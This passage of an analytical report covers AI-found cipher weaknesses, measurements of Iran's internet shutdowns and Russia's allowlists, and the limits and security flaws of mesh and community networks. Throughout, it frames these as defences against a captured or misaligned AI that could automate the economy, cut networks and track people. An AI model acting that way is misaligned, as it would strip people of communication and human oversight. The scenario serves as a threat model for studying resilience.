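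The public does not know which algorithms are weak, how much easier the attacks become or how much computing power they would require. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the companies or the government can read other people's messages or, if so, how long they have been able to.

The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies did not announce a pause in their statement. Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) that researchers should disclose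 such findings carefully but not slow down. In her view, nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

Two companies found weaknesses independently, which supports Goldwasser's view. But both companies are at the frontier, and a project a year behind might have needed another year to find the same weaknesses. A small team working with one government would also be very well placed to exploit what it learned if someone took control of the team.

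### What depends on the weak ciphers

The weaknesses are most likely in RSA, elliptic-curve cryptography, or both, because the recommended post-quantum standards mainly replace these two methods. The companies have not confirmed this. Both methods are forms of public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key over a line that others can overhear, and lets anyone check a digital signature.

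If an attacker could break these methods in practice, it could read much of the traffic on networks that still used them. It could also decrypt messages it had recorded years earlier, even if the networks had since upgraded. Forged signatures might be worse, because people install a program's updates on the strength of a signature showing that they come from its developers. An attacker who could forge that signature could send every user a hostile version. Tor has long used elliptic curves to set up its encrypted connections and identify its relays, and Bitcoin uses them to prove that an owner has authorised a payment.

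Replacing cryptography takes much longer than fixing an ordinary bug. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the richest technology companies in the world, had planned to finish their own move to post-quantum methods several years from now. They have brought it forward to the first half of 2027, up to seven months after their statement. If a hostile leader had found the weaknesses and kept quiet, defenders who were 3, 6 or 12 months behind and needed the same seven months to upgrade would have been exposed for 10, 13 or 19 months. A volunteer network would probably need longer, because thousands of people would have to upgrade.

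Green was fairly optimistic in July. In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduces, he argued that the timing of AI becoming good at breaking ciphers could hardly have been better, since the world was already replacing its public-key methods and could test the new ones before relying on them. He made an exception for the possibility that AI undermines all the hard problems, or that we live in "Minicrypt", the theorist Russell Impagliazzo's name for a hypothetical world in which ordinary ciphers and digital signatures work but public-key encryption is impossible.

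In such a world, people who had exchanged keys in person could still write to each other in secret, much as Benda's circle passed typescripts by hand. Strangers could not set up a private connection over an open line without a trusted go-between, so a secure network for millions of people would be very hard to build.

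## Field measurements of national internet shutdowns

A government that controls every cable leaving its country can stop nearly all foreign traffic at the border without breaking ciphers or hunting for hidden proxies. Iran's government did this in June 2025, in January 2026 and from 28 February 2026. Iran has about 90 million people, and most of its internet users already had tools for getting around censorship. Companies and universities abroad tracked all three shutdowns, which makes them the best-measured contest so far between a state and its population's alternative ways of getting online.

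### Filtering at the border

Networks announce routes to one another for the addresses they can reach. Egypt's government withdrew the country's routes in January 2011, which made Egypt unreachable. In June 2025, Iran's government left the routes in place and discarded the traffic instead. Madory (2026), who analyses internet traffic for the American company Kentik, explains in *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting* that this method suits a government better because the government can still let chosen people and services through while blocking everyone else.

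Such filtering is easy in Iran because one state company carries the vast majority of foreign traffic. *Iran's Stealth Internet Blackout* (2025) traced the June filtering to a central gateway at the border.

The June shutdown came during a twelve-day war with Israel. *Insights into an Iranian Internet Shutdown* (Anonymous, Niere and colleagues, 2026) describes it using measurements from a rented server in Iran that the researchers were already using to test the country's censorship. Early in the month, the filter blocked about 15 percent of the 9,000 website names they tried. Just before the shutdown, QUIC, a newer method of making fast web connections, failed for all 9,000. The researchers then lost contact with their server for seven days.

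The researchers conclude that the complete outage lasted about two days, preceded by four days of preparation and followed by five of recovery. These phases largely explain why other accounts give lengths from two and a half days to two weeks. The server was on a single network, and some other networks recovered several days earlier.

Iran's January shutdown followed protests that began on 28 December. At first the authorities slowed or cut connections in some districts, but these disruptions were too local to show up in national traffic figures. On 8 January, traffic fell to almost nothing in a little over two hours. IODA, a monitoring project at the Georgia Institute of Technology, sends test messages to addresses around the world and records which respond. About 98 percent of Iran's routes for IPv4, the older and more common type of internet address, were still in place, but responses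 fell to about 3 percent.

The third shutdown began within hours of American and Israeli airstrikes on 28 February and lasted 87 days. The routes again mostly stayed up, but Cloudflare measured traffic at well under 1 percent of its previous level.

| Shutdown | Near-total outage | Domestic network | Main alternatives that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | About 2 days | Running | Circumvention tools |
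| January 2026 | About 10 days | Cut at first, back by 17 January | Some satellite terminals, a few proxies |
| From 28 February 2026 | 87 days | Running | Messaging inside Iran, shared satellite links |

### From a blackout to an allowlist

Iran has spent more than a decade building the National Information Network, a domestic network on which banks, shops and state services can run without a connection to the global internet. In January the government cut even this network, along with text messages, many landlines and the special SIM cards that normally give officials unfiltered access. Filterwatch, a project that monitors internet restrictions in Iran, reports that the authorities then restored access in stages. Text messages returned around 15 January, domestic services such as the ride-hailing app Snapp came next, and Google Search followed on 18 January.

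From then on, the border filter was an allowlist, which blocks everything its operators have not approved, including tools they have never heard of. Snowflake's kind of disguise helps only if the traffic appears to go to an approved service, so a proxy at an unapproved address fails even if its traffic looks harmless.

The list approved some services for everyone, such as search engines and app stores, and also approved particular people. Officials, state media and loyalists kept unfiltered access through "white SIM cards", while merchants at the Tehran Chamber of Commerce could apply for a connection by proving their identity in person, registering a fixed address and signing a pledge not to misuse it. This made approved users easy to trace, so sharing their access was risky.

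Most of this system was ready by 28 February. Filterwatch's *Wartime Digital Isolation* (2026) reports that the switch to the domestic network was much smoother than in January. Mobile operators soon began selling foreign access to approved customers. One plan, "Pro Internet", required a business licence and charged 8,000 tomans (about $0.05) per gigabyte for ordinary foreign traffic, and five times as much for sites that Iran normally blocks.

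Madory (2026) found in *Iran's Internet Blackout* that, 48 days into the shutdown, approved traffic was growing steadily and was orders of magnitude greater than during the January blackout. A government spokesperson had said that access was going to people who could "carry the voice of the government further". *Internet and Airstrikes* (Madory, 2026) shows a drop in the remaining traffic on 15 March, which coincided with a reported crackdown on approved users who passed their access on to others.

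### How far the connection recovered

On 26 May the government began reopening Iran's connection to the global internet, and within days estimates put the country's internet at 40, 60 or 86 percent of normal. These figures mostly measure different things. OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026) explains that the monitoring group NetBlocks estimated how many devices could connect, while Kentik measured how much data moved.

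| Monitor | What it measured | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetBlocks | Ability of devices to connect | Before the cutoff | About 86% by 28 May |
| Kentik | Volume of data | Before 8 January | 39% on 27 May, about 60% on 29 May |
| Cloudflare | Traffic on its own network | Highest level of 2026 | 40% at the peak on 26 May |

Timing explains some of the spread in the measurements. *Iran begins restoring internet access after record 2093-hour blackout*, by Zaikova, reports that on the first day NetBlocks put the connection at more than a third of normal and Kentik put it at less than 10 percent. Location also matters. Cloudflare (2026) found that 91.6 percent of web requests came from Tehran early in the restoration, so a national average could rise while most provinces stayed nearly offline.

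*Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) gives traffic after the first restoration as 25 percent of the earlier level, whereas Filterwatch gives 58.9 percent for 12 February. These figures need to be compared with care because the lower one comes from a report published on 28 January, one day after broader access returned. Both show only a partial recovery, even though IODA's measurements of the underlying network had almost returned to normal.

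Filterwatch's *The Illusion of Reconnection* (2026) argues that the authorities created this gap deliberately, reopening the gateways so that automatic monitors would register a recovery but keeping bandwidth low. The head of the state infrastructure company said instead that restoring traffic after such a long disruption takes several days. Kentik's rising figures are consistent with slow repairs, but repairs alone do not easily explain why some protocols kept failing or why approved users had much better access. The evidence that service was poor is stronger than the evidence that the government intended it.

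Some changes do not show up in total traffic. In *Iran*, emot (2026) used Cloudflare data to show that mobile devices' share of human web traffic fell from around 40 percent in late 2025 to between 19 and 25 percent after the restoration. Human traffic had by then returned to roughly its level before the latest shutdown, but access was already restricted before that shutdown.

### What people could still use

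In June 2025, the filter cut Iran's foreign traffic by about 90 percent over the whole disruption. Aceto and colleagues report that makers and distributors of circumvention tools coordinated their work and kept millions of people partly online. They give no precise count, and "partly online" may mean only a slow connection for part of the day. The effort was still a considerable success, but the government tightened its methods before the next shutdown.

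In January, none of the tools that relied on an ordinary connection worked, according to Aceto and colleagues. For nearly everyone, software that had worked six months earlier no longer did. Filterwatch's field reports include a few exceptions. Some people got through with proxy settings that volunteers shared, in one case in the comments under articles on state-approved news sites. Filterwatch calls these minor successes and could not establish whether the proxies were safe.

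Circumvention tools recovered quickly once international internet access was partly restored. Psiphon, which tries several kinds of disguised connection in turn, had more than four million daily users during the partial restoration in late January and February. Tests by the measurement project OONI still classed Psiphon as blocked in that period. Both findings can be true if the tests failed on some connections while users eventually found others that worked. Circumvention tools seem to need a gap in the filtering, but even a small gap can let many people connect.

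Satellite internet does not need such a gap, because it bypasses the country's cables. Since the 2022 protests, activists had smuggled about 50,000 Starlink terminals into Iran, which connect to SpaceX's satellite service. In January Starlink made the service free there, and Filterwatch credits the terminals with connecting thousands of people. The terminals were expensive, illegal and visible on a roof. A recent law treated using one as espionage, which could carry the death penalty.

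Jamming further reduced their value. In some areas, Starlink connections at times lost up to 80 percent of their data packets. At that rate, a sender needs five attempts on average to deliver a packet, and most calls and video would fail at much lower loss rates. Elsewhere the jamming had little or no effect. In early March, Filterwatch observed no direct jamming of Starlink over a two-day period, although interference with satellite navigation continued across the country. These observations suggest that jamming can ruin connections locally, but they do not show that Iran could jam Starlink continuously across the whole country.

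During the third shutdown, more owners shared their satellite links by running private relays at home that friends and relatives could connect to over the domestic network. Filterwatch estimates that this could multiply a terminal's reach by up to 20. If all 50,000 terminals worked, each served a household of four, and sharing multiplied each terminal's reach by 20, Starlink would reach 4 million people, less than 5 percent of the population. The real number was probably far lower. Only about 600 Starlink users had downloaded one of the main sharing tools in the previous month, and a terminal could cost $4,000, about twice its price a few weeks earlier.

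DeltaChat, an app that sends encrypted messages through email servers, may have been the most widely used alternative in March. Volunteers ran servers inside Iran, so people could write to each other over the domestic network but not to anyone abroad. Filterwatch estimates around a million active accounts, based on reports from server operators. It could not verify this figure, and one person may have several accounts.

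Filterwatch also reports that an app of this kind served hundreds of thousands of people in January over domestic infrastructure that kept running, but the same report says elsewhere that the state cut the domestic network on 8 January. Both can be true if most of this use came after the network returned, or if parts of the network never went down. Neither DeltaChat nor a shared Starlink link can serve people in another part of the city without a working domestic network. Both survived in March partly because the government chose to keep that network on.

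People with no network could still use apps that pass messages between nearby phones over Bluetooth. Monitors abroad can barely detect the use of these apps or of Starlink, so the available user numbers come mainly from developers, volunteers and activists. These sources know their own tools well but also benefit if those tools appear successful.

All of these tools together fell far short of replacing a national internet. Madory, who supports work on such tools, wrote in January that "no amount of circumvention tooling can restore service to 90 million people".

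### Who helped whom

Many people cannot find, install or configure these tools by themselves. ASL19 and Gazzetta, two groups that work on access to information in censored countries, ran a survey about the June 2025 shutdown. In it, 76 percent of respondents said they had helped others, some by setting up software and others just by recommending it. Filterwatch, which cites the survey, concludes that Iran had millions of technical volunteers and informal helpers.

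That conclusion holds only if the respondents resembled the population, and Filterwatch doesn't report the sample size or how the researchers found respondents. A survey that recruits through circumvention tools or activist networks will mostly reach those who already know how to get online. People who lost their connection and had nobody to ask are likely to be missing. Some respondents may also remember being more helpful than they were, while others may hide the help they gave because they fear the authorities.

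The conclusion might still be correct. If only one Iranian in 20 resembled the respondents, 76 percent of that group would be about 3.4 million people. But the one in 20 is a guess that can't be checked from the survey as cited. The survey is better evidence that helping was common among people who used these tools than of how many people helped nationwide.

The helpers also had fewer tools in later shutdowns. In June they could pass on working software, but by January they needed a satellite terminal, a rare working proxy or a server inside the country. In March, some phone users received text messages from a sender labelled "POLICE" that threatened to block their lines and refer them to the courts if they repeatedly connected to the international internet. Helpers who set up servers for others presumably faced greater risk.

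### What the shutdowns cost

Filterwatch cites an estimate that Iran's economy lost about 5 trillion tomans a day in January. At the exchange rate Filterwatch used in March, this is around $31 million a day, or 35 cents per person. If the third shutdown had the same daily cost, the total over 87 days would have been about $2.7 billion. The true figure may have been lower because domestic services kept running, and it is hard to separate from war damage.

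The losses fell first on shops, freelancers and their families. Iran's communications minister acknowledged that around 10 million people depend on the digital economy. In a national poll that a presidential aide published in May, 47.5 percent of respondents reported harm to their business or income, and 8.2 percent wanted to keep the existing restrictions. The government feels such losses indirectly, through lower tax revenue, public anger and complaints from its own officials.

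These pressures seem to have had some effect. Filterwatch attributes the selective reopening in January to economic losses, foreign pressure and domestic unrest. In May, a committee that the president had set up voted 9 to 2 to restore access. A court ordered the committee's authority suspended and guests on state television attacked its decisions, but the government went ahead anyway. Negotiators also appeared close to a more lasting truce, so the cost of the shutdown was probably not the only reason for ending it.

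A government that relies on companies to carry out a shutdown can lose their cooperation, but it can also replace their managers. After the January shutdown, the authorities forced out the head of Irancell, one of the largest mobile operators. Public reports suggested that he had resisted the shutdown, while industry insiders said he had disagreed only about the technical method. His replacement had close ties to the defence ministry.

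The government's most effective response was to make the shutdown easier to sustain. The domestic network kept banks and shops working, and the allowlist restored access to the global internet for businesses and supporters whose complaints mattered most. In April, Madory warned that these exceptions could reduce the pressure to reopen the internet for everyone else.

A simple formula shows why this matters. Let L be the population's daily loss from a complete shutdown, w the share of that loss that exceptions prevent, and v how much the ruler cares about each toman of the rest, from 0 to 1:

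cost to the ruler = v × (1 − w) × L

Taking L as 5 trillion tomans gives the following daily costs. The values of v and w are only illustrations.

| Losses that exceptions prevent | Ruler cares about all the remaining loss | Ruler cares about a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 trillion | 0.5 trillion |
| 40% | 3 trillion | 0.3 trillion |
| 80% | 1 trillion | 0.1 trillion |

A ruler in the bottom right corner loses one-fiftieth as much as one in the top left, although both have cut off the same unapproved tools. The two shutdowns in 2026 fit the idea that smaller losses allow longer shutdowns. The near-total phase lasted about ten days when the government had cut even its domestic network, and 87 days when it had kept that network and prepared exceptions. Two cases cannot prove this link, and the war gave the government another reason to continue.

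### After the reopening

After the restoration, Iran's internet was still worse than it had been in 2025. ACLED's *Has Iran really restored internet access?* (2026) reported in June that connections were extremely slow and that many Iranians' VPNs no longer worked or had become too expensive. NetBlocks' research director told BBC Verify, as quoted by the Miami Herald, that every restoration in Iran had brought tighter controls than before.

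Most Iranian internet users nonetheless kept using circumvention tools. In a June 2026 survey by the Iranian Students Polling Agency, 74.4 percent said they used them, compared with 78.6 percent a year earlier. According to Filterwatch's *A Fraying Connection* (2026), 71.5 percent still used foreign social media, and only 24 percent used domestic platforms alone. The communications ministry commissioned the 2026 survey, so some respondents may have hidden their use of banned services. These figures are strong evidence that Iranians had not given up on the wider internet, but they come from a period when international access was partly open.

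Getting around the filter had become more expensive. About 6 percent of users were spending over 1 million tomans (roughly $5.30) a month on circumvention tools. Filterwatch reports that on 23 October the authorities approved internet price increases of up to 40 percent, the third rise in less than a year. Users pay the full rate for foreign traffic, while the state subsidises domestic platforms. A price difference like this discourages use of the outside internet without a visible shutdown.

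Iranian officials still disagreed about how far to restrict the internet. On 3 September, RFE/RL's *Iran Moves To Tighten Grip On The Internet With New Bill* described a draft law to intensify censorship and limit access. Days later, First Vice-President Mohammad Reza Aref said that filtering weakened the state's control over security because it pushed so many people onto VPNs, according to Vesti.az's *Власти Ирана раскритиковали блокировки интернета*. Over the same months, the authorities announced measures against satellite internet and cut the phone lines of businesses that sold through Instagram.

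### Mobile shutdowns in Russia

Russian authorities have used a more limited version of the same approach. From May 2025 they repeatedly switched off mobile internet in many regions for hours or days at a time, saying that Ukrainian drones used mobile networks to navigate. Home and office connections mostly stayed on. In September 2025 the digital ministry published a list of services that would keep working on phones during the shutdowns, including the government services portal, the social network VKontakte, the search company Yandex and Max, a state-backed messenger. The ministry later extended the list, and the shutdowns continued in 2026.

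Russia's allowlist on mobile networks stops an ordinary VPN for the same reason as in Iran, but people in Russia could usually connect over a fixed line at home. Iran's government tried a similar partial shutdown in 2022, when it cut mobile networks at night during protests and traffic on fixed lines rose. Such shutdowns make it harder for people to coordinate in the street but allow most businesses to keep operating.

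Russia's experience suggests that a government can introduce an allowlist gradually, without first cutting off the country. Each time the list grows, banks, shops and their customers have less reason to object, and foreign tools become less useful when people most need an alternative.

### An opponent that needs the economy less

Iran's rulers left openings because they needed shops to trade, ministries to communicate and supporters to speak to the outside world. The owners of a captured AI system would probably have similar reasons at first, but v in the formula above would fall as they automated the economy.

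Greater capability could also increase w, just as a more accurate traffic detector would block fewer innocent connections. Iran's government had to approve services and people one at a time. A much better AI could review applications for access and restore almost every connection the economy needed while still blocking the alternatives.

A misaligned system that no longer needed human workers could turn off even the domestic network that carried DeltaChat and the shared Starlink links. January's blackout briefly approximated this when a government with nothing like superhuman intelligence left nearly all of its population without a usable alternative.

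Iran's control was still limited to its own territory. It could jam satellite signals locally and punish people who owned terminals, but the satellites, their operator and the makers of the tools were all outside the country. The international body that regulates radio frequencies had urged Norway, which shares responsibility for Starlink's registration, to have the service in Iran disabled, but Starlink continued to operate there. An opponent that controlled both the cables and the satellite operator could have shut off satellite access without jamming.

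## The record of mesh and community networks

Iran's blackout in January 2026 disabled nearly every tool that needed an internet connection. A mesh network works without one because its devices relay messages for one another by radio, and it has no central provider that a government could order to switch it off. Protesters in several countries have installed mesh apps for this reason. But the more people use a mesh, the less each of them can send, and there is very little evidence on how many messages arrive.

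### Three kinds of mesh

Suppose a protester wants to message a friend on the far side of a crowded square, but her phone's radio reaches only ten metres. Her phone sends the message to every phone in range. Each of them keeps a copy and passes it to any phone that lacks it, until a copy reaches the friend. Engineers call this flooding. If the message is encrypted, the phones in between can't read it.

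The best-known app of this kind is Bitchat, which Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey released in July 2025. Schmidheiser and Radenkovic (2026) explain in *Distributed Intelligent Ad Hoc Routing Agents for Communication at Protests* that it floods messages over Bluetooth but delivers them directly if the two phones are already connected. According to the Russian website Lifehacker, a message can make up to seven hops of about 100 metres, and phones keep it for 12 hours if the recipient is out of reach. Gizmodo puts the range in a crowd at 30 metres. On these figures, seven hops would cover 210 to 700 metres, unless somebody carries the message further.

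Meshtastic uses separate radios that link to a phone and cost as little as $20. EFF (2026), a guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, recommends them for sending text across a neighbourhood or city without using the phone network. Their signals can travel for kilometres, but on the usual settings they carry only about one kilobit per second. A 250-byte text takes about two seconds to send, and other radios in range should stay silent during that time.

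Community networks are much faster. Residents fix antennas to their roofs or run cables between buildings, and carry each other's traffic over links that stay in place for years. The equipment that provides this speed also leaves the networks open to attack, because an opponent can see the antennas and cut the cables.

### Why each user's share shrinks

In 2000 the engineers Piyush Gupta and P. R. Kumar worked out how much traffic a wireless mesh can carry. *Towards a Simple Relationship to Estimate the Capacity* (2013) and *On the Fundamental Relationship Determining the Capacity* (2012) condense the few steps behind their result into a short formula.

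In one model, n devices are scattered at random over a square with sides of length 1. Each device transmits W bits per second over a range r and has data for another device chosen at random.

1. While one device transmits, its neighbours have to keep quiet. One transmission occupies an area of about r², so about 1/r² transmissions can happen at once, and together they send W/r² bits per second.
2. A typical message has to cross a good part of the square, which takes about 1/r hops. The network therefore sends every bit about 1/r times, which leaves W/r bits per second of useful traffic.
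3. The n devices share this, so each gets about W/(nr).

A shorter range leaves more for everyone, but if the range is too short, some devices have no neighbours. The shortest range that keeps all of them connected is about √(log n / n). Putting this into W/(nr) gives each device's share:

W / √(n log n)

| Devices | Share of each, compared with 100 devices |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 |
| 1,000 | about 1/4 |
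| 10,000 | about 1/14 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1/170 |

Later work slightly improved on this. *Throughput Scaling in Random Wireless Networks* (2007) describes ways to reach about 1/√n even with randomly placed devices, so going from 100 to 10,000 devices cuts each one's share 10-fold instead of 14-fold. One method uses short hops wherever possible and longer ones only for the few devices that are hard to reach.

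The formula assumes that people write to random others across the whole network. If they write mostly to their neighbours, messages need few hops and each device's share hardly shrinks as the network grows. Flooding shrinks the share faster, because every message occupies the whole network. The network can then deliver a total of only about W bits of new messages per second, however many devices it has, so each device's share falls as 1/n. Going from 100 to 10,000 devices cuts that share 100-fold.

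### Letting people carry the messages

Matthias Grossglauser and David Tse found a way around the limit in 2002. In their scheme, a device hands its message to a passing device, which carries it until it meets the recipient. Each bit needs only two transmissions, so the data rate available to each device no longer has to fall as the network grows.

The recipient has to wait, though, because walking five kilometres across a city takes about an hour and most people are not heading towards the recipient. Grossglauser and Tse assumed that every device eventually wanders over the whole area, but people mostly move between the same few places. Anix is an experimental system for broadcasting messages from phone to phone over a large area. Its designers found that a message may take close to a day to reach 90 percent of the network, according to Schmidheiser and Radenkovic.

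A day's delay would be fine for a newsletter or a software update, but it would seriously handicap people trying to coordinate against an AI that can break into a company network in 15 hours.

### Simulated protests

The capacity formulas ignore much of what happens when many phones transmit in a crowd. *Amigo* (Inyangson, Radway and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 phones for an hour, including the collisions when two nearby phones transmit at once. It based the phones' movements on a guide that Hong Kong protesters wrote in 2019. Each phone sent one short message a minute to a group chat of 25 people.

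They compared flooding with their own method, in which phones in the same small area elect a leader to exchange messages for the group. The table shows the share of messages that arrived.

| Type of protest | Flooding | Elected leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | 100% | 100% |
| Human chain | 100% | 99.9% |
| March | 87% | 73% |
| Building a barricade | 27% | 2.5% |
| Stand-off with police | 3% | 0.6% |

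The last two cases did badly because people were often ten metres or more apart, and the simulated radios reached only ten metres. A mesh may therefore fail when protesters scatter, which is probably when they need it most.

Crowding causes a different problem, congestion. When the 100 phones stood close together, flooding used about 423 million transmissions to deliver 6,000 messages, or roughly 70,000 each. About four-fifths of the transmissions failed, and the messages got through only because there were so many copies. Using elected leaders instead of flooding took about 2,250 transmissions per message. Inyangson and colleagues calculate that a very dense crowd could put 1,600 people within range of each phone, so congestion at a real protest could be far worse.

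Schmidheiser and Radenkovic reran the simulations with less storage on each phone. When each phone could hold only about 200 messages, flooding during a march delivered the average message to 12 of its 24 recipients, and the leader method delivered it to six. Deliveries dropped sharply once the phones' storage filled up. With 100 times as much storage, the leader method reached nearly everyone in most situations and typically took four to six minutes to reach 90 percent of a message's recipients.

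The two teams got very different results for the simulated stand-off with police. Schmidheiser and Radenkovic found that the average message reached about 18.5 of 24 people, or 77 percent, while Inyangson and colleagues found 0.6 percent with the same method and the same amount of storage. Schmidheiser and Radenkovic built on the earlier team's code and used similar settings, but they could not explain the gap. Until someone explains it, the simulations are poor evidence about scattered crowds.

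The simulations also provide little evidence about large protests, because the simulator could not handle more than a few hundred phones. A single run with 250 took a week on a powerful computer.

### Downloads are not deliveries

Many people have downloaded Bitchat during unrest. In Nepal, people installed it about 48,000 times on 8 September 2025, during protests that soon brought down the government, according to Gizmodo. Indonesians had installed it 12,581 times by 3 September, also during protests. Invezz (2026) also mentions waves of adoption during protests in Madagascar and after a hurricane in Jamaica, but gives no figures for either.

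Aceto and colleagues report more than 72,000 downloads of Noghteha, a Persian version of Bitchat, between 8 and 10 January 2026. Hardly anyone in Iran could reach an app store after the evening of 8 January, so many of these downloads must have come just before the cutoff or from people abroad. EFF says that Iranians used Bitchat "with some success" but doesn't say how many messages got through.

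Download estimates differ widely for Uganda, where the government cut off the internet before an election in January. Varghese, Singh and Soni (2026), reporting for Reuters, cite a research firm's count of just over 28,000 that year. WeeTracker's *Uganda Falls Silent Online, But A New 'Bluetooth' Lifeline Rises* gives the developer's figure of more than 400,000. The two figures may cover different periods, but that is unlikely to explain a 14-fold difference.

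The difference affects whether a mesh could have worked at all. When devices are scattered at random, a network spans the whole area only if each device has about 4.5 others in range on average. Kampala, the capital, covers about 189 square kilometres, so it would need about 27,000 evenly spread phones with a range of 100 metres, or 300,000 with a range of 30 metres. If every Ugandan download was in Kampala and everyone kept the app running, the lower count would be just about enough at 100 metres but far too low at 30. The higher count would be enough at either range, although Bitchat's seven-hop limit would still stop a message from crossing the city unless somebody carried it.

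In practice, many phones drop out. Lifehacker warns that a phone leaves the mesh when its owner closes the app or the phone suspends it to save power. Many owners also lose interest. The National (2026) describes the excitement after Bitchat's launch as brief, though downloads surged again in March in places such as Iran.

None of these sources counts delivered messages, and Bitchat has no central server that could record them. The clearest report on field performance describes a failure. During the 2019 Hong Kong protests, some people turned to Bridgefy, an older Bluetooth app, when the messenger Telegram was unavailable, and Inyangson and colleagues report that Bridgefy could not handle the load. The protesters interviewed for *Collective Information Security in Large-Scale Urban Protests* (2021) relied heavily on Telegram and WhatsApp, both of which need the internet.

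### The security record

People who joined Bridgefy's mesh also took a risk. *Mesh Messaging in Large-scale Protests* (Albrecht, Blasco and colleagues, 2021) found that outsiders could track the app's users, work out who was in contact with whom and pose as someone else, and that its encryption did not effectively keep messages secret. *(In)Security of Mobile Apps in Developing Countries* (2024) adds that an attacker could disable the mesh with a "zip bomb", a small file that expands to an enormous size when a phone opens it. Bridgefy's developers later adopted the encryption software behind Signal, a widely trusted messenger, but researchers broke the app again in 2022.

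Reviewers also reported several critical flaws in Bitchat within weeks of its release, and Lifehacker notes that one of them allowed impersonation. The developers have since updated the app, but Aceto and colleagues point out that neither Bitchat nor Noghteha had undergone an independent security audit. Noghteha is more worrying because its developers do not publish its code and it was more widely used in Iran.

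Meshtastic has had weaknesses too. *Privacy mesh for local communications*, a discussion on a privacy forum, explains that anyone with a group channel's key can pose as another member. Version 2.5 of the radios' software addressed this for direct messages. Stronger protection for groups is difficult because it would add data to every message, and the radios can send very little data.

Human researchers found these flaws in small apps without help from AI models like those that broke into AISI's test network. A leading AI could probably find more, and one flaw would expose every phone running the same version of an app.

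An opponent can also jam the network by transmitting noise on the same frequencies, which drowns out nearby phones or radios. Aceto and colleagues mention a claim that a Ugandan government team blocked Bitchat by blocking Bluetooth, but nobody has published technical details or confirmed it. Jamming one public square is much easier than blocking Bluetooth across a whole country, which would take an enormous number of transmitters. Jamming would also disrupt wireless headphones and card readers, but a government facing a protest may accept that.

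Encryption does not hide where a signal comes from. Police with directional antennas can locate a transmitter, and if a Meshtastic radio can reach a friend five kilometres away, police at that distance can detect it too. Better routing can also make users easier to trace. Schmidheiser and Radenkovic reduced the number of hops by having phones record which other phones they had encountered, but they acknowledge that this requires lasting identifiers and compromises users' privacy. A capable AI could combine such records with signals from many sensors and follow far more people than a police force could.

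### Getting the app

An app that works without the internet still has to get onto people's phones. Scroll.in's *Amid youth protests, Centre directs blocking of messaging app* (2026) reports that protesters in central Delhi used Bitchat in July 2026 while the authorities restricted internet access there. According to Bitcoin Magazine, India's cybercrime agency told GitHub, the website where the developers publish the code, to restrict access within three hours. In its notice, quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Protesters Use Bitchat to Bypass Internet Shutdown; Govt Seeks Takedown* (2026), the agency argued that criminals and terrorists could use the app to keep communicating despite lawful restrictions.

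GitHub complied, but this had limited effect because other people had already copied the code (Downes, 2026, *bitchat*). The government then did more damage in October, when it had the app removed from Apple's and Google's Indian stores (Senjo, 2026, *India orders removal of Jack Dorsey's Bitchat app from stores*). Apple also removed Bitchat from its Chinese store on the orders of China's internet regulator (Islam, *Apple Removes Dorsey's Bitchat From China App Store Over Rules*).

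Mesh apps already on people's phones can keep exchanging messages. Android owners can usually install an app from a file a friend sends them, but iPhone owners depend much more on Apple's store. EFF considers low uptake the main weakness of mesh apps, since installing them is even harder once a shutdown has begun. An opponent that controlled the app stores could ensure that few people had a mesh app before a shutdown, and an opponent that controlled the phones' operating systems could disable the remaining copies.

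### A network that Spain tolerated and one that Cuba absorbed

Community networks have a longer record than phone apps. Guifi.net began in 2004 in rural Catalonia, where commercial broadband was poor. Anyone could add an antenna if they also carried other people's traffic. Volunteers, town councils and small companies extended the network and later added optical fibre. By 2018 it had more than 35,000 active nodes.

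Its growth is consistent with the capacity limit because directional antennas interfere with each other much less than phones do, and fibre carries long-distance traffic without using radio spectrum. But the fibre and the main relay stations carry so much of the traffic that they become chokepoints.

The Spanish state posed little threat to Guifi.net. A foundation represents the network and is registered as a telecommunications operator, and local councils cooperated with it. The network also connects to the ordinary internet through commercial carriers. Guifi.net therefore shows that a community can build and maintain a large network for two decades, but the network has never had to survive an opponent.

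Havana's Street Network, or SNET, was more vulnerable. Cuban gamers began linking their computers in the early 2000s with Wi-Fi antennas and cables strung between houses. Eduardo Pujol and colleagues measured SNET in 2017 with its operators' help and found that it reached tens of thousands of households. It had games, forums and its own versions of popular websites, but no connection to the internet. The organisers banned political discussion and pornography so that the authorities would leave them alone.

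This worked until 2019. In May the communications ministry published rules that legalised small private networks but limited their transmitters to 100 milliwatts and banned cables across streets. SNET could not cover the city under those limits. Some users protested, but in August the administrators agreed to move SNET's services to a state-run chain of computer clubs, which used the national telephone company's network.

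The government made the network's essential equipment illegal and offered the administrators a way to keep the games running, so it did not need to arrest everyone or find every cable. Many users probably cared more about the games than about who owned the cables. Whoever controls a captured AI system could offer people a similar bargain, with a better service than their own network could provide.

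SNET survived for almost two decades because the authorities tolerated it, which is the weakest of the three kinds of survival. Its organisers tried to look harmless, but they could not hide equipment on thousands of roofs.

### What a mesh could carry

People avoiding a dominant AI could use a mesh to warn each other, arrange meetings and send instructions. Somebody with a suitable computer could also run an open-weight model at home and let neighbours send it questions over the mesh, since the questions and answers are only text.

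The table gives rough transfer times, assuming nobody else is using the link and nothing has to be sent twice. The Bluetooth speed is an optimistic guess for a path of several hops.

| What people send | Meshtastic, 1 kilobit/s | Bluetooth mesh, 100 kilobits/s | Community fibre, 1 gigabit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A text message (250 bytes) | 2 seconds | Under a second | Under a second |
| A question to an AI and its answer (4 kilobytes) | 32 seconds | Under a second | Under a second |
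| A small open-weight model (4 gigabytes) | 1 year | 4 days | 32 seconds |
| A large open-weight model (500 gigabytes) | 127 years | 15 months | 67 minutes |

A community could not train a large model over a network of phones or Meshtastic radios, because the computers must repeatedly exchange updates that can be as large as the model itself. A single exchange over a Bluetooth mesh would take more than a year. Fibre would make the exchanges feasible, but the community would still need thousands of specialised chips.

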